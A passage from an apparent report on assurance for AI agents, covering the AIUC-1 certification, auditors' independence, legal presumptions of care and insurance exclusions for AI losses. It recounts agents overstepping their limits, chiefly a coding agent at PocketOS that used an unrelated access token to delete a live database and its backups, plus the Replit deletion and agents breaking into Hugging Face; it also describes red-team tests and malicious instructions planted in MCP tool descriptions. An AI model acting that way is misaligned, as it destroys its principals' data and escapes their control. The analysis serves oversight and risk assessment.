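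AIUC describes some requirements as optional, including flagging risky outputs for human review (C007) and letting users stop or redirect the agent (C009). A company may also choose whether to include ongoing monitoring across its risk categories (C008). Logging is mandatory, but a certified company may not have to read a sample of its logs.

AIUC's response gives an example similar to the shop's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The auditor reviews the settings that limit the agent to approved tools, the caps on transactions and the records of tool calls. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. An outside tester then tries to get the agent to issue refunds it shouldn't, open restricted data or make decisions outside its job.

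This would probably expose a shop that put its refund limit only in the agent's instructions. But AIUC-1 doesn't prescribe the limit, which could be $200 or $20,000, so a buyer has to ask what it is.

The Replit case shows another gap in the July text, which has no specific requirement to keep development and live databases apart or to practise restoring a backup. The text does require safeguards against unauthorised tool calls, and it lists sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running code) as an optional practice. These provisions could lead a good auditor to question Replit's shared database, but the auditor would have to make the connection.

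### From scoping to retest

Certification begins with scoping, when the company chooses which agent to submit. The Cloud Security Alliance says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, meaning those with the most independence, the most sensitive data or the worst possible consequences. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as one and which tools and data to include. Buyers should check that the certificate covers the agent, model version and tools they will actually use.

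AIUC's staff then compare the company's policies, technical documents, safeguards and testing procedures with the requirements, and help it close any gaps before the audit. AIUC also issues the certificate, so some readers will see this help as close to a conflict of interest.

An outside auditor assesses the controls. The British standards body BSI, which performs these audits, says its part covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. According to the audit firm Sensiba, the auditor has to review the live system's code, configuration and logs. This matters because a written refund policy may differ from the rule the software applies.

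AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the material from both parts, and then issues the certificate. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by the maker of a certified customer-service agent, estimates that the whole process takes four to ten weeks, depending on how well the applicant already manages its AI. The Cloud Security Alliance gives a typical range of four to eight weeks.

During an eight-week application, the shop's agent would handle about 180,000 real conversations. The mandatory requirements do not include estimating how often the agent fails from a random sample of these conversations. AIUC could cheaply add this requirement for agents already in use, which would give buyers and insurers the figure they most want.

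The certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months and a full reassessment each year. Zeltser recommends that buyers ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Quarterly tests are frequent for a certification, but an agent can change between them. Suppose the shop moves to a new model a week after a test. AIUC-1 requires the shop to test the change itself and have a named person approve it. The published requirements don't include another outside test until the next quarterly one, nearly 300,000 conversations later. If the new model fails on one extra conversation in a hundred, almost 3,000 customers will have had a bad answer or a wrong refund by then.

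AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that certain changes should trigger a fresh assessment of whatever they affect. These include a new model, new instructions, new tools and higher transaction limits. A bank that follows this advice would reassess its agents sooner than AIUC-1's own timetable requires.

### No published pass mark

AIUC's published requirements don't state how many tests an agent must pass. They require outsiders to test for invented answers, record the results and track the repairs. An agent that invents answers in 1% of tests and one that does so in 5% could both meet these requirements, though AIUC may apply thresholds privately. Buyers can't compare two certified agents without seeing their test reports.

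Companies' published numbers don't fill the gap. KPMG (2026) announced that aIQ Capture, an internal platform built by the US accounting firm, had undergone more than 900 technical tests for invented answers, risky subjects, unsafe content, attacks and other problems, but it didn't publish the number of failures. If 180 of the tests were for invented answers and the platform passed them all, the 3/n rule would give a ceiling of 1.7% for the failure rate on such questions. The tests are deliberately hard, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower, but it could also be higher if users ask about things the testers didn't think of.

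There are reasonable arguments against a universal pass mark. An agent that misstates the colour of a shirt does less harm than one that misstates a drug dose. Companies could also tune their agents to a known test. In its refund example, AIUC leaves the financial institution to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A pass mark would also misjudge some agents. Suppose AIUC allowed at most two invented answers in each round of 400 tests. An agent that invents answers 1% of the time would have about a 24% chance of passing one round but only a 0.3% chance of passing four quarterly rounds in a row, so repeated testing would filter it out well. However, an agent with a rate of 0.25% would have a 28% chance of failing at least one of the four rounds, even though it would pass any single round 92% of the time. AIUC would need a rule for retesting agents that fail narrowly, and companies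 would press for a lenient one.

Publishing the results would avoid most of these problems. A certificate could list the number of tests and failures of each kind, and buyers could set their own limits.

The standard contains one number that resembles a threshold. It gives a 10% change in performance on the company's tests as an example of a change that might need formal approval. This is far too loose for a reliable agent. If the success rate falls from 99% to 90%, the agent fails ten times as often, but its performance has changed by only about 9%. A threshold based on the failure rate would work better.

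### Quarterly revisions

AIUC revises its AIUC-1 standard every quarter. In the first quarter of 2026 it merged the requirement to record approvals of system changes into the accountability requirement, and the requirement to share transparency reports into the transparency policy requirement. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a catalogue entry for the January version, lists 49 requirements ("controls").

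The July release has two more, almost certainly A008 and B010 judging by the numbering. Both are mainly relevant to agents that write software. Under A008, an agent should notice when a user pastes a password or access key into a conversation, keep it out of the code it writes and store it safely. B010 covers secure code, such as database queries that an attacker can't hijack. One of its suggested checks is that any outside software package the agent wants to use exists. This would catch a package that the model had invented, unless an attacker had already published one under that name.

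The July text also covers in detail the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. Companies should restrict agents to approved MCP servers, the programs that offer the tools, and verify who is calling those servers. They may also watch for changes to a tool's description after approving it. This is sensible because the model reads the description as text, so whoever controls the server could add a malicious instruction months after the company's review.

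Because the standard changes often, valid certificates can be based on different versions of it. A company certified in August 2026 against the July text would still hold that certificate in June 2027, after three more scheduled revisions. A buyer comparing two certificates needs to know which version each auditor used, and AIUC recommends that assurance records state the version.

### Who holds a certificate

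The certified companies include Fin, Harvey, Cursor, Lovable and KPMG. The automation company UiPath obtained its certificate in March 2026 after tests covering more than 2,000 risk scenarios, according to the unsigned online guide *AIUC-1*. BlackLine, which sells accounting software, received its certificate in November, according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

BlackLine calls itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to be certified. KPMG was the first of the four biggest accounting firms, ElevenLabs the first voice company, and Fieldguide the first AI platform for audit and advisory work, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*. With so many companies the first of their kind to be certified, there can't be many certificates yet, and part of their value for now is in marketing.

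That may change, because in October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, launched a joint assurance certification with AIUC (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the report on general security and data controls that American business customers routinely request from software vendors (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). A vendor that already pays for a SOC 2 report every year might add the agent tests with little extra effort, and its customers' purchasing departments would know how to process the result.

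### What official bodies ask for

Governments have so far produced much more guidance for agents than binding rules. NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative is a programme of work, so an auditor can't certify an agent against it. Identity matters in practice because a shop whose five agents share one login can't tell from its payment records which agent sent a refund, and can't cut off one without stopping the other four.

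In July 2026, the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, announced a focus group on keeping agents identifiable and under human control (Constantin, 2026, *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). Such groups do preparatory work for standards, which can take years to develop.

Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises companies to limit an agent's access and independence before deployment, make named people accountable, test whole tasks and tool use, release the agent gradually, monitor it, and tell users what it can do. The advice is good and close to what careful teams already do, but it is voluntary and lets companies decide how many tasks to test and how many failures to accept.

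The European Union's AI Act imposes substantial monitoring duties only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and generally has 15 days to report a serious incident. The deployer must monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

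These duties were set to start in August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were late with the detailed technical standards that companies would use to comply.

The monitoring duties normally wouldn't cover the shop's refund agent or Air Canada's chatbot, even after 2027, because customer service isn't on the Act's high-risk list. The main duty for such agents is to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act therefore doesn't require anyone to count these agents' mistakes, even if they cost the deployer a great deal of money.

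Financial regulators may go further. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board consulted on twelve practices for banks and other financial institutions that use AI. By AIUC's account, the draft covers limits on tools and transactions, human approval, emergency stops and monitoring of each action. It also says that a bank should check the steps an agent takes, because the agent may reach the right result improperly.

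AIUC objected to the part of the draft that encourages institutions to log an agent's written reasoning. A model's displayed reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, a limitation acknowledged in an annex to the draft. AIUC would rather have institutions record inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and results, and treat the model's explanation as an unverified extra. The Replit deletion supports AIUC's view, because a log of the agent's commands would be much better evidence of what happened than the agent's apology.

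### Detailed rules and general rules

A general standard stays current longer than a detailed one but gives little guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 was published before most companies had any agents, and its requirement to assess risks applies to agents unchanged. But a developer can't use it to learn how to secure an MCP server.

AIUC revises AIUC-1 quarterly, but some of its references are still out of date. The July 2026 text suggests that companies base their list of possible attacks on a 2023 NIST classification. NIST replaced that document in March 2025, and AIUC cites the newer version elsewhere in the same response. The text also gives ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements from 2022, before ChatGPT, as an example of an industry benchmark for harmful answers. Both references are only examples, so they do little harm, but they show how hard it is to keep 180 practices current.

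AIUC-1 is also more general than it looks. A requirement is often a single broad sentence, such as an instruction to implement safeguards against invented answers, and most of the detail is given only as examples. This design is sensible because AIUC can update the examples without changing the aim, and a company can use a better safeguard than the one listed. But the auditor then has the difficult task of judging whether an unfamiliar safeguard is good enough. Published test results would make that judgement easier to check, because the agent's failure rate matters more than the method used to reduce it.

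The best way to choose between detailed and general standards would be to see which reduces losses, but no published study yet links any of the four to fewer losses from AI agents. The certificates are too new, and few companies disclose what their agents' mistakes cost.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 5% of companies with agents suffer a serious loss each year, and certification halves that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 900 certified companies and 900 similar uncertified ones for a year. Finding similar companies would be difficult, because those that volunteer for an audit are probably more careful to begin with. The standard is also revised quarterly, so the certified companies would not all have met the same version.

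Insurers may start relying on certificates before they have evidence that certified agents lead to fewer claims. Trout and colleagues recommend that reinsurers encourage insurers to treat certain standards as a sign of lower risk, and possibly as a minimum condition for cover. Trout works at AIUC, which would benefit if its standard, AIUC-1, were among them. A certificate is plausible as a sign of lower risk, because a company that has limited its agent's tools and had outsiders test the agent by attacking it should on average be less risky to insure than one that has done neither. Requiring a certificate for cover would be premature, and it would leave insurers without the uncertified policyholders whose claims they need for comparison.

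## Who audits agents, how independently, and what a certificate counts for in law

An insurer that treats a certificate as a sign of lower risk is relying on an auditor it didn't choose. The auditor may have examined an older version of the agent, or may want the client to hire it again next year. A court that sees the certificate after a loss has the same problems.

### What an auditor does

An audit of the shop's refund agent would start by setting the scope of the audit. According to the guide *AIUC-1*, the auditor and the client first define the agent and review how it is built. AIUC suggests the scope may need to include the model version, instructions, guardrails, data sources, tools, permissions, spending limits and the points where a human gives approval.

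The auditor then collects evidence on whether each control could work as designed and whether it did work during the period. To check the rule that a manager must approve refunds above $200, the auditor could read the code and then check past refunds. Suppose the auditor picks 25 of the month's 2,000 large refunds at random and finds an approval for each. By the calculation for clean records, as many as 11% of the large refunds could lack approval. A sample that small can show that the shop uses the rule, but not that the rule rarely fails.

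If one of the 25 refunds has no approval, the auditor reports it as an exception, usually with the shop's explanation. The missing approval may be a slip if a clerk was supposed to ask the manager. It is more worrying if a coded guardrail was supposed to hold the refund, because a program that lets one refund through will let through every refund like it.

An auditor can test the agent or rely on someone else's tests. Auditors for AIUC-1, such as Schellman (2026), the first firm AIUC authorised, rely on AIUC's tests, so a buyer who trusts the auditor must also trust AIUC about how the agent behaved.

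### When customers use something else

Suppose a vendor sells a customer-service agent to many shops and obtains a certificate for it in March. By June, one of the shops is using it differently:

| | Certified in March | In use in June |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Older model | Its replacement |
| Tools | Look up orders, issue refunds | The same, plus cancel subscriptions |
| Refund limit | $50 | $500 |
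| Instructions | The vendor's | The vendor's, plus two pages from the shop |

The certificate is still valid and still decent evidence that the vendor keeps logs and has a plan for incidents. It is weak evidence that the agent handles refunds correctly, because the model has changed and a wrong refund can now cost ten times as much. It is no evidence that the agent cancels subscriptions correctly. If 10,000 of the shop's conversations each month involve a cancellation and the agent gets 5% of them wrong, the shop has 500 failures a month that the audit could not have found.

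The vendor in this example has to certify something definite, and the shop wants to adapt what it buys, so neither has been dishonest. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, auditors should confirm that companies using other firms' AI do not rely solely on their providers' audits. The shop could test just the differences. For example, 300 randomly chosen cancellations without an error would put the failure rate for cancellations below about 1%.

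### Who checks the auditors

ISO publishes ISO/IEC 42001 but leaves certification to other organisations, which it calls certification bodies. National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain and NABCB in India, check that these certifiers are competent. In July 2025 ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI to its general rules for certifiers. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) sets out both sets of rules, including these:

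- Auditors need at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year with AI systems, and recent auditing experience.
- Certifiers may not advise their certification clients on managing AI, security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits.
- Certifiers may not outsource the work.
- If a client withholds confidential material that the audit can't do without, the audit can't take place.
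- Certifiers must publish their procedures for suspending and withdrawing certificates.
- Each certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products or services.

ISO 42001 audits are mostly about management, so a vendor that advertises an "ISO 42001 certified agent" is misusing its certificate. Auditors need only one year of experience with AI systems, which is little preparation for judging an agent's guardrails but matters less when the audit is mostly about management.

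AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. Sensiba has provisional status while it completes a witness audit, in which an experienced assessor typically watches the new auditor at work. The other auditors include Schellman, Coalfire, BDO and Grant Thornton. Several, including Schellman, Sensiba and BSI, hold outside accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, so an independent body has checked that they can audit a management system. That accreditation doesn't cover AIUC's tests or its decisions about who gets a certificate.

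AIUC also helps applicants close gaps before it certifies them, which ISO/IEC 42006 would forbid if AIUC were certifying against ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC could submit to similar outside checks. ISO says ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of schemes for certifying AI products under ISO/IEC 17065, the general standard for product certifiers.

Many firms that offer AI assurance are outside both systems. BSI (2025) counted hundreds in Britain and warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Most of them probably lack accreditation for this work, because a firm can sell AI tests or advice without it. BSI sells accredited certification, so it gains when buyers distrust unaccredited providers. It also reports that AI developers provide many of these services. A developer that assures other companies' AI may be judging its own customers or competitors.

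### The conflict-of-interest dispute

AIUC writes its standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. An easier standard would attract more applicants, a lenient test would please them, and each new certificate would add a potential insurance customer.

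Lenny Zeltser agrees in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that this chain of incentives raises the most important question about the scheme. He compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which helped inflate the ratings. Zeltser adds that vendors choose their own auditors. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2 reports.

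Vendors also choose and pay their ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, so an objection to AIUC based on payment alone would apply to that standard too. Even a nonprofit investigator can depend on the company it is investigating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which providers charge for their models, and that OpenAI paid for the credits.

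An ISO certifier is overseen by an accreditation body and may not advise its clients. AIUC has neither restraint, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if it were lenient. Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues write that agents must meet certain benchmarks to be certified, but AIUC's published requirements don't include those benchmarks. AIUC also has no published procedure for agents that fail a quarterly test, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. None of this shows that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed.

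### How much AIUC stands to lose

AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to certify strictly, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Rune Kvist, its chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". The reply has some force, since the credit-rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated, but how much depends on the share of losses AIUC bears.

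That share is probably small. Mindgard reports that AIUC is a managing general agent partnered with the insurer Beazley, so Beazley pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission on premiums and may earn more if claims are low. This arrangement is common for new kinds of insurance. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2025) reports that Armilla, another managing general agent, offers cover for AI failures, with Chaucer leading the insurers behind it.

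The terms of AIUC's arrangement don't appear in these accounts. In a hypothetical contract of this kind, an insurer could collect $10 million in premiums, pay AIUC a 20% commission, spend $1 million on its own costs, and give AIUC a fifth of any remaining profit.

| Claims | AIUC receives | Insurer's result |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $2.4 million | $1.6 million profit |
| $8 million | $2.0 million | $1.0 million loss |
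| $20 million | $2.0 million | $13.0 million loss |

AIUC would bear $400,000 of the first $3 million in extra claims and none of the next $12 million. It would earn $200,000 in basic commission on every additional $1 million of premiums, no matter how risky the agents are.

AIUC's larger stake is in its future business. An insurer that lost $13 million would probably stop letting AIUC write policies, and AIUC-1 would lose much of its value as a sign of quality. This deterrent is real but slow, and the rating agencies had reputations to protect too. Insurance losses also deter AIUC only for the agents it insures. A company can get a certificate without buying a policy, and AIUC then earns its certification fees but has no insurance losses if the agent fails.

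Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories as a better precedent for AIUC. American property insurers founded it in 1894, and it wrote electrical safety standards and tested and certified products. But those insurers paid the fire claims themselves. AIUC's incentives would be closer to theirs if it had to pay, for example, the first 20% of every claim on an agent it certified.

AIUC didn't mention its insurance business in its statement of interest to the Financial Stability Board, but it did warn the board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1 certification because AIUC tests every certified agent, so a weakness its tests miss could be present in all of them.

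### What a certificate is worth in court

Under American common law, a certificate will almost never settle a negligence case by itself, according to Trout and colleagues. The court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and often weighs the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would have prevented. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

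B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

Suppose a separate test database costs $5,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of destroying customers' records worth $2 million from 1% to 0.1%. It prevents $18,000 of expected harm a year, so a company without one would look careless, whatever certificate it held. By contrast, paying staff $30 an hour to read all of the shop's 100,000 monthly conversations would cost about $100,000 a month. If the agent's mistakes cost customers $38,000 a month, the formula doesn't require the shop to read everything, though it may still require cheaper precautions, such as reading the conversations that involve large refunds.

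The documents behind a certificate can matter more than the certificate itself. Test results, approval records and audit reports can show which precautions a company took and when, and Trout and colleagues expect them to help insurers defend policyholders. But they can also help someone suing the company. If an audit in March found that a shop had issued refunds without approval and the shop did nothing, a customer who lost money in June could use the report to show that the shop knew about the problem.

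Trout and colleagues also predict that American courts will look to NIST's AI framework more than to ISO/IEC 42001. In cybersecurity cases, courts rarely refer to the corresponding ISO standard and prefer NIST's framework, apparently because it is free and comes from a government body. The prediction suits AIUC, which has mapped AIUC-1 to the NIST framework, but the cybersecurity cases make it plausible.

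Evidence of care is useful only when liability depends on care. If a shop's agent makes a binding contract at the wrong price, the shop may owe the customer the difference, however carefully it tested the agent. Care mattered in the Air Canada case, which a Canadian tribunal decided under similar principles. An audit file with tests on bereavement fare questions would have given the airline evidence of care, if it had corrected any wrong answers the tests found.

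### Licensed verifiers

Some lawmakers want outside approval to carry more legal weight. Under one model, a government licenses private "independent verification organisations" to assess AI products that developers or deployers voluntarily submit. If a product passes, the company is legally presumed to have taken proper care. The government can revoke a verifier's licence for poor work.

In a negligence case the injured person normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption adds little if any good evidence of carelessness can overcome it. If the law demands unusually strong evidence, the company gets considerable protection and some injured customers will go without compensation.

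A strong presumption would make lawsuits more predictable for companies and insurers, but it would depend on the quality of the tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are still notoriously difficult to build. Trout and colleagues warn that a law could also lock in a premature or outdated standard. Verifiers that compete for clients would have the same reason as auditors to be lenient, so much would depend on whether the state actually revoked licences.

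California has gone furthest. The first version of SB 813 would have shielded companies from some liability in return for voluntary certification, but it stalled in 2025. Its supporters then planned to change the legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed a revised SB 813 on 9 September 2026. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)).

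StateScoop's account of the new laws doesn't mention a presumption of care, so lawmakers appear to have dropped the original bargain. The June version of SB 813 gave a state agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating verifiers, according to CalMatters. In November, Newsom released a plan for implementing the state's new AI laws. Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, welcomed the plan (Fathom, 2026).

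Other states have done less. Virginia's bill originally provided for verifiers licensed by a state agency (Virginia General Assembly, 2026), but the law the governor signed in April only requires a legislative commission to evaluate the idea, according to Fathom (2026). Fathom also reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot. A bill in Ohio would have the attorney general license verifiers (Ohio Legislature, *H. B. No. 628*), and the Minnesota Legislature has received a similar proposal. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would set up a federal framework for outside verification, according to Fathom (2026). Illinois requires annual outside audits, but only of major developers of frontier models, so its law doesn't cover a business that merely uses an agent.

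Any state that enacts a presumption will have to decide how far it extends. If a verifier approves an agent that can refund up to $50 and a shop then raises the limit to $500, the law could withdraw the presumption entirely, or keep it for losses that the higher limit didn't cause. The second rule is fairer to the shop, but a court would have to work out what the agent would have done under the old limit.

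## What insurance policies exclude and what they cover

A licensed verifier's approval may one day help a company defend a lawsuit, but the company needs insurance to pay for the damage. Many companies that use agents still rely on policies written on the assumption that people make the mistakes and carry out the attacks. A deletion in April 2026 is a good test of those policies.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

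PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment when a login credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It looked for an access token, which works like a password, found one in an unrelated file and sent a delete command. The command erased the live database and its backups, which were both on that volume, in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, recounts the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

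The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He also contacted lawyers.

Railway then recovered the data, and Crane shared the news on Monday, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Some retellings, including Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), leave out the recovery. It matters for insurance because three days without recent records cost much less than losing them for good.

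Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and he writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted to one purpose. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane and Railway both accept that the token was valid and that Railway's system carried out the command as it would have for any customer. Railway has since made such deletions reversible for 48 hours.

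### Which policy would pay

Crane's account doesn't mention insurance or say how much money was lost. Suppose the deletion cost PocketOS $60,000 in recovery work and lost income, and cost a hundred rental companies $2,000 each, which they now demand from PocketOS.

| Policy | What it usually requires | PocketOS's own $60,000 | The customers' $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A security failure, a privacy breach or a network interruption | Disputed | Disputed |
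| Technology errors and omissions | A customer's claim over a mistake in a technology service | No | Probably, unless the policy excludes AI |
| General liability | Injury, damage to physical property, or harm such as libel | No | No |
| Crime | Theft or fraud | No | No |
| AI liability | A claim over a failure of the insured agent | Probably not | Yes, if the policy names this agent and this kind of failure |

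Coverage under the cyber policy is the hardest to predict. Such policies pay for restoring systems and lost income, but often only after an event the policy defines, such as "unauthorized access". Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) points out that an agent may start with valid credentials and permission to be in the system, so there may be no such event. PocketOS's insurer could argue that the company ran the agent itself and that the token allowed the deletion. George Gerchow, a security expert quoted in IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), also says the token allowed the deletion, as a criticism of how PocketOS had set up its systems.

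PocketOS could answer that nobody gave the agent this token or asked it to delete anything. That argument would be fairly strong if the policy covered unauthorised *use* of a system, but weaker if it covered only unauthorised *access*. Chubb, a large insurer, suggests that brokers check whether an exclusion for authorised instructions could block a claim. Lowenstein Sandler (2025), a law firm, warned of similar disputes over chatbots that reveal private information without any "system intrusion".

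PocketOS would do better with a policy that covers interruptions from any cause. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, expects that cyber or property policies may cover lost income when, for example, a logistics platform that uses AI breaks down. Even under such a policy, the insurer could argue that the interruption ended when PocketOS restored the old copy and its software ran again, although three months of bookings were missing.

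Technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) insurance is the better fit for the customers' claims. The law firm Barclay Damon explains in a podcast that this form of professional liability insurance protects a company against claims over mistakes in its technology services or products. The rental companies could complain that PocketOS kept its only recent backups in the same place as the original, without having to establish why the agent deleted them. But this policy pays other people's claims, so PocketOS would still bear its own $60,000.

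Almost every business has general liability insurance, but the standard American form doesn't count electronic data as physical property and doesn't cover purely financial losses. It wouldn't have covered the fare difference that Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt, because that loss was purely financial.

### Silent coverage

Until recently few policies mentioned AI at all. If a company's chatbot libelled somebody, the insurer would treat the claim like one over an employee's libel, because nothing in the policy distinguished them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*

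Insurers had the same experience with hacking about twenty years ago. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* describes how businesses successfully argued that ordinary policies covered their losses because the policies didn't exclude them. Insurers then excluded cyber losses from those policies and sold cyber insurance separately.

Lyons writes that insurers are nervous about AI because one mistake can lead to thousands of identical claims. For example, a badly calibrated vision system inspecting products on an assembly line can approve a whole defective batch before anyone notices. Insurers have little loss history to help them price that risk.

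### The January 2026 endorsements

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms on which most American general liability policies are based. It shares its initials with the international body behind ISO/IEC 42001 but has no connection with it. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, pages that an insurer attaches to a policy to change its terms. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

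| Form | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate cover for products and finished work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes libel, invasion of privacy and copying somebody's work in an advertisement.

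All three forms define generative AI the same way. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, applies the term to any machine-learning system or model that has been trained on data and can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code. Any agent that runs on a language model meets this definition. An older program trained to choose among stored replies might also meet it, since its output is a response.

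The phrase "arising out of" extends the exclusion further. American courts often require only some causal connection, so AI doesn't have to be the main cause of the loss. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

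Suppose a shop's AI agent tells a customer that an electric heater is safe to use in a bathroom, and she gets a shock. General liability insurance would normally cover her injury, but the CG 40 47 exclusion would remove that cover. If a person instead gave her the advice after reading a manual that a language model had helped to edit, the insurer could still try to use the exclusion. The shop would reply that courts read exclusions narrowly and interpret unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. Courts have not yet settled how broadly these exclusions apply.

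The endorsements change less than people fear for most agents in production today, because an agent that issues refunds or writes code mainly causes financial losses, which general liability insurance seldom covered even before the endorsements.

### Exclusions in professional policies

An exclusion in a professional liability (E&O) policy is more serious, because that policy is the most likely to pay for an agent's bad advice or deleted records. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for its E&O policies and for those that protect directors and pension plan managers. The exclusion applies to claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*.

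Berkley's wording also excludes claims over a company's statements about AI, breaches of AI laws, and official demands to investigate or monitor AI risks, according to Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers who represent policyholders. Because the wording includes the word "alleged", it could give the insurer grounds to refuse the claim if the rental companies sued PocketOS over its backups and mentioned the agent in passing. Harrington replaces "artificial intelligence" with "computers" in the exclusion to show how little cover would remain once most work involves AI.

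TechRepublic's *Insurers Get Risk Averse With AI Coverage* (2025) reported that AIG and Great American, like Berkley, were asking regulators in November 2025 for permission to limit claims from agents and chatbots.

### From a filing to a policy

American insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators before they use it. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force. These counts don't show how many policies contain the exclusions, because one insurer filing one form in 30 states can create 30 records, and "in force" means only that the insurer may use the form.

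Regulators have rarely objected to AI exclusions. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", reports figures from Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings. By 21 April, regulators had approved just over 41% of the AI exclusions and rejected under 1%, which means they approved about 98% of those they had decided on. PYMNTS cites a separate count in which regulators approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. When regulators refused, they objected to overly broad wording, poor definitions of generative AI, conflicts with state AI laws, and terms that relieved the insurer of its duty to defend the policyholder in court.

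Insurers often file a form in reserve and attach it only to the policies of customers they consider risky. The broker Gallagher reports in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on actual policies. Nobody has published a count of those policies, which would be a much better measure of how many businesses have lost cover.

### How cyber insurers responded

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported that cyber insurers were generally clarifying how existing policy wording applies to AI instead of excluding it, and that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies in summer 2026. QBE's head of cyber said that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the cyber policy still covers the losses.

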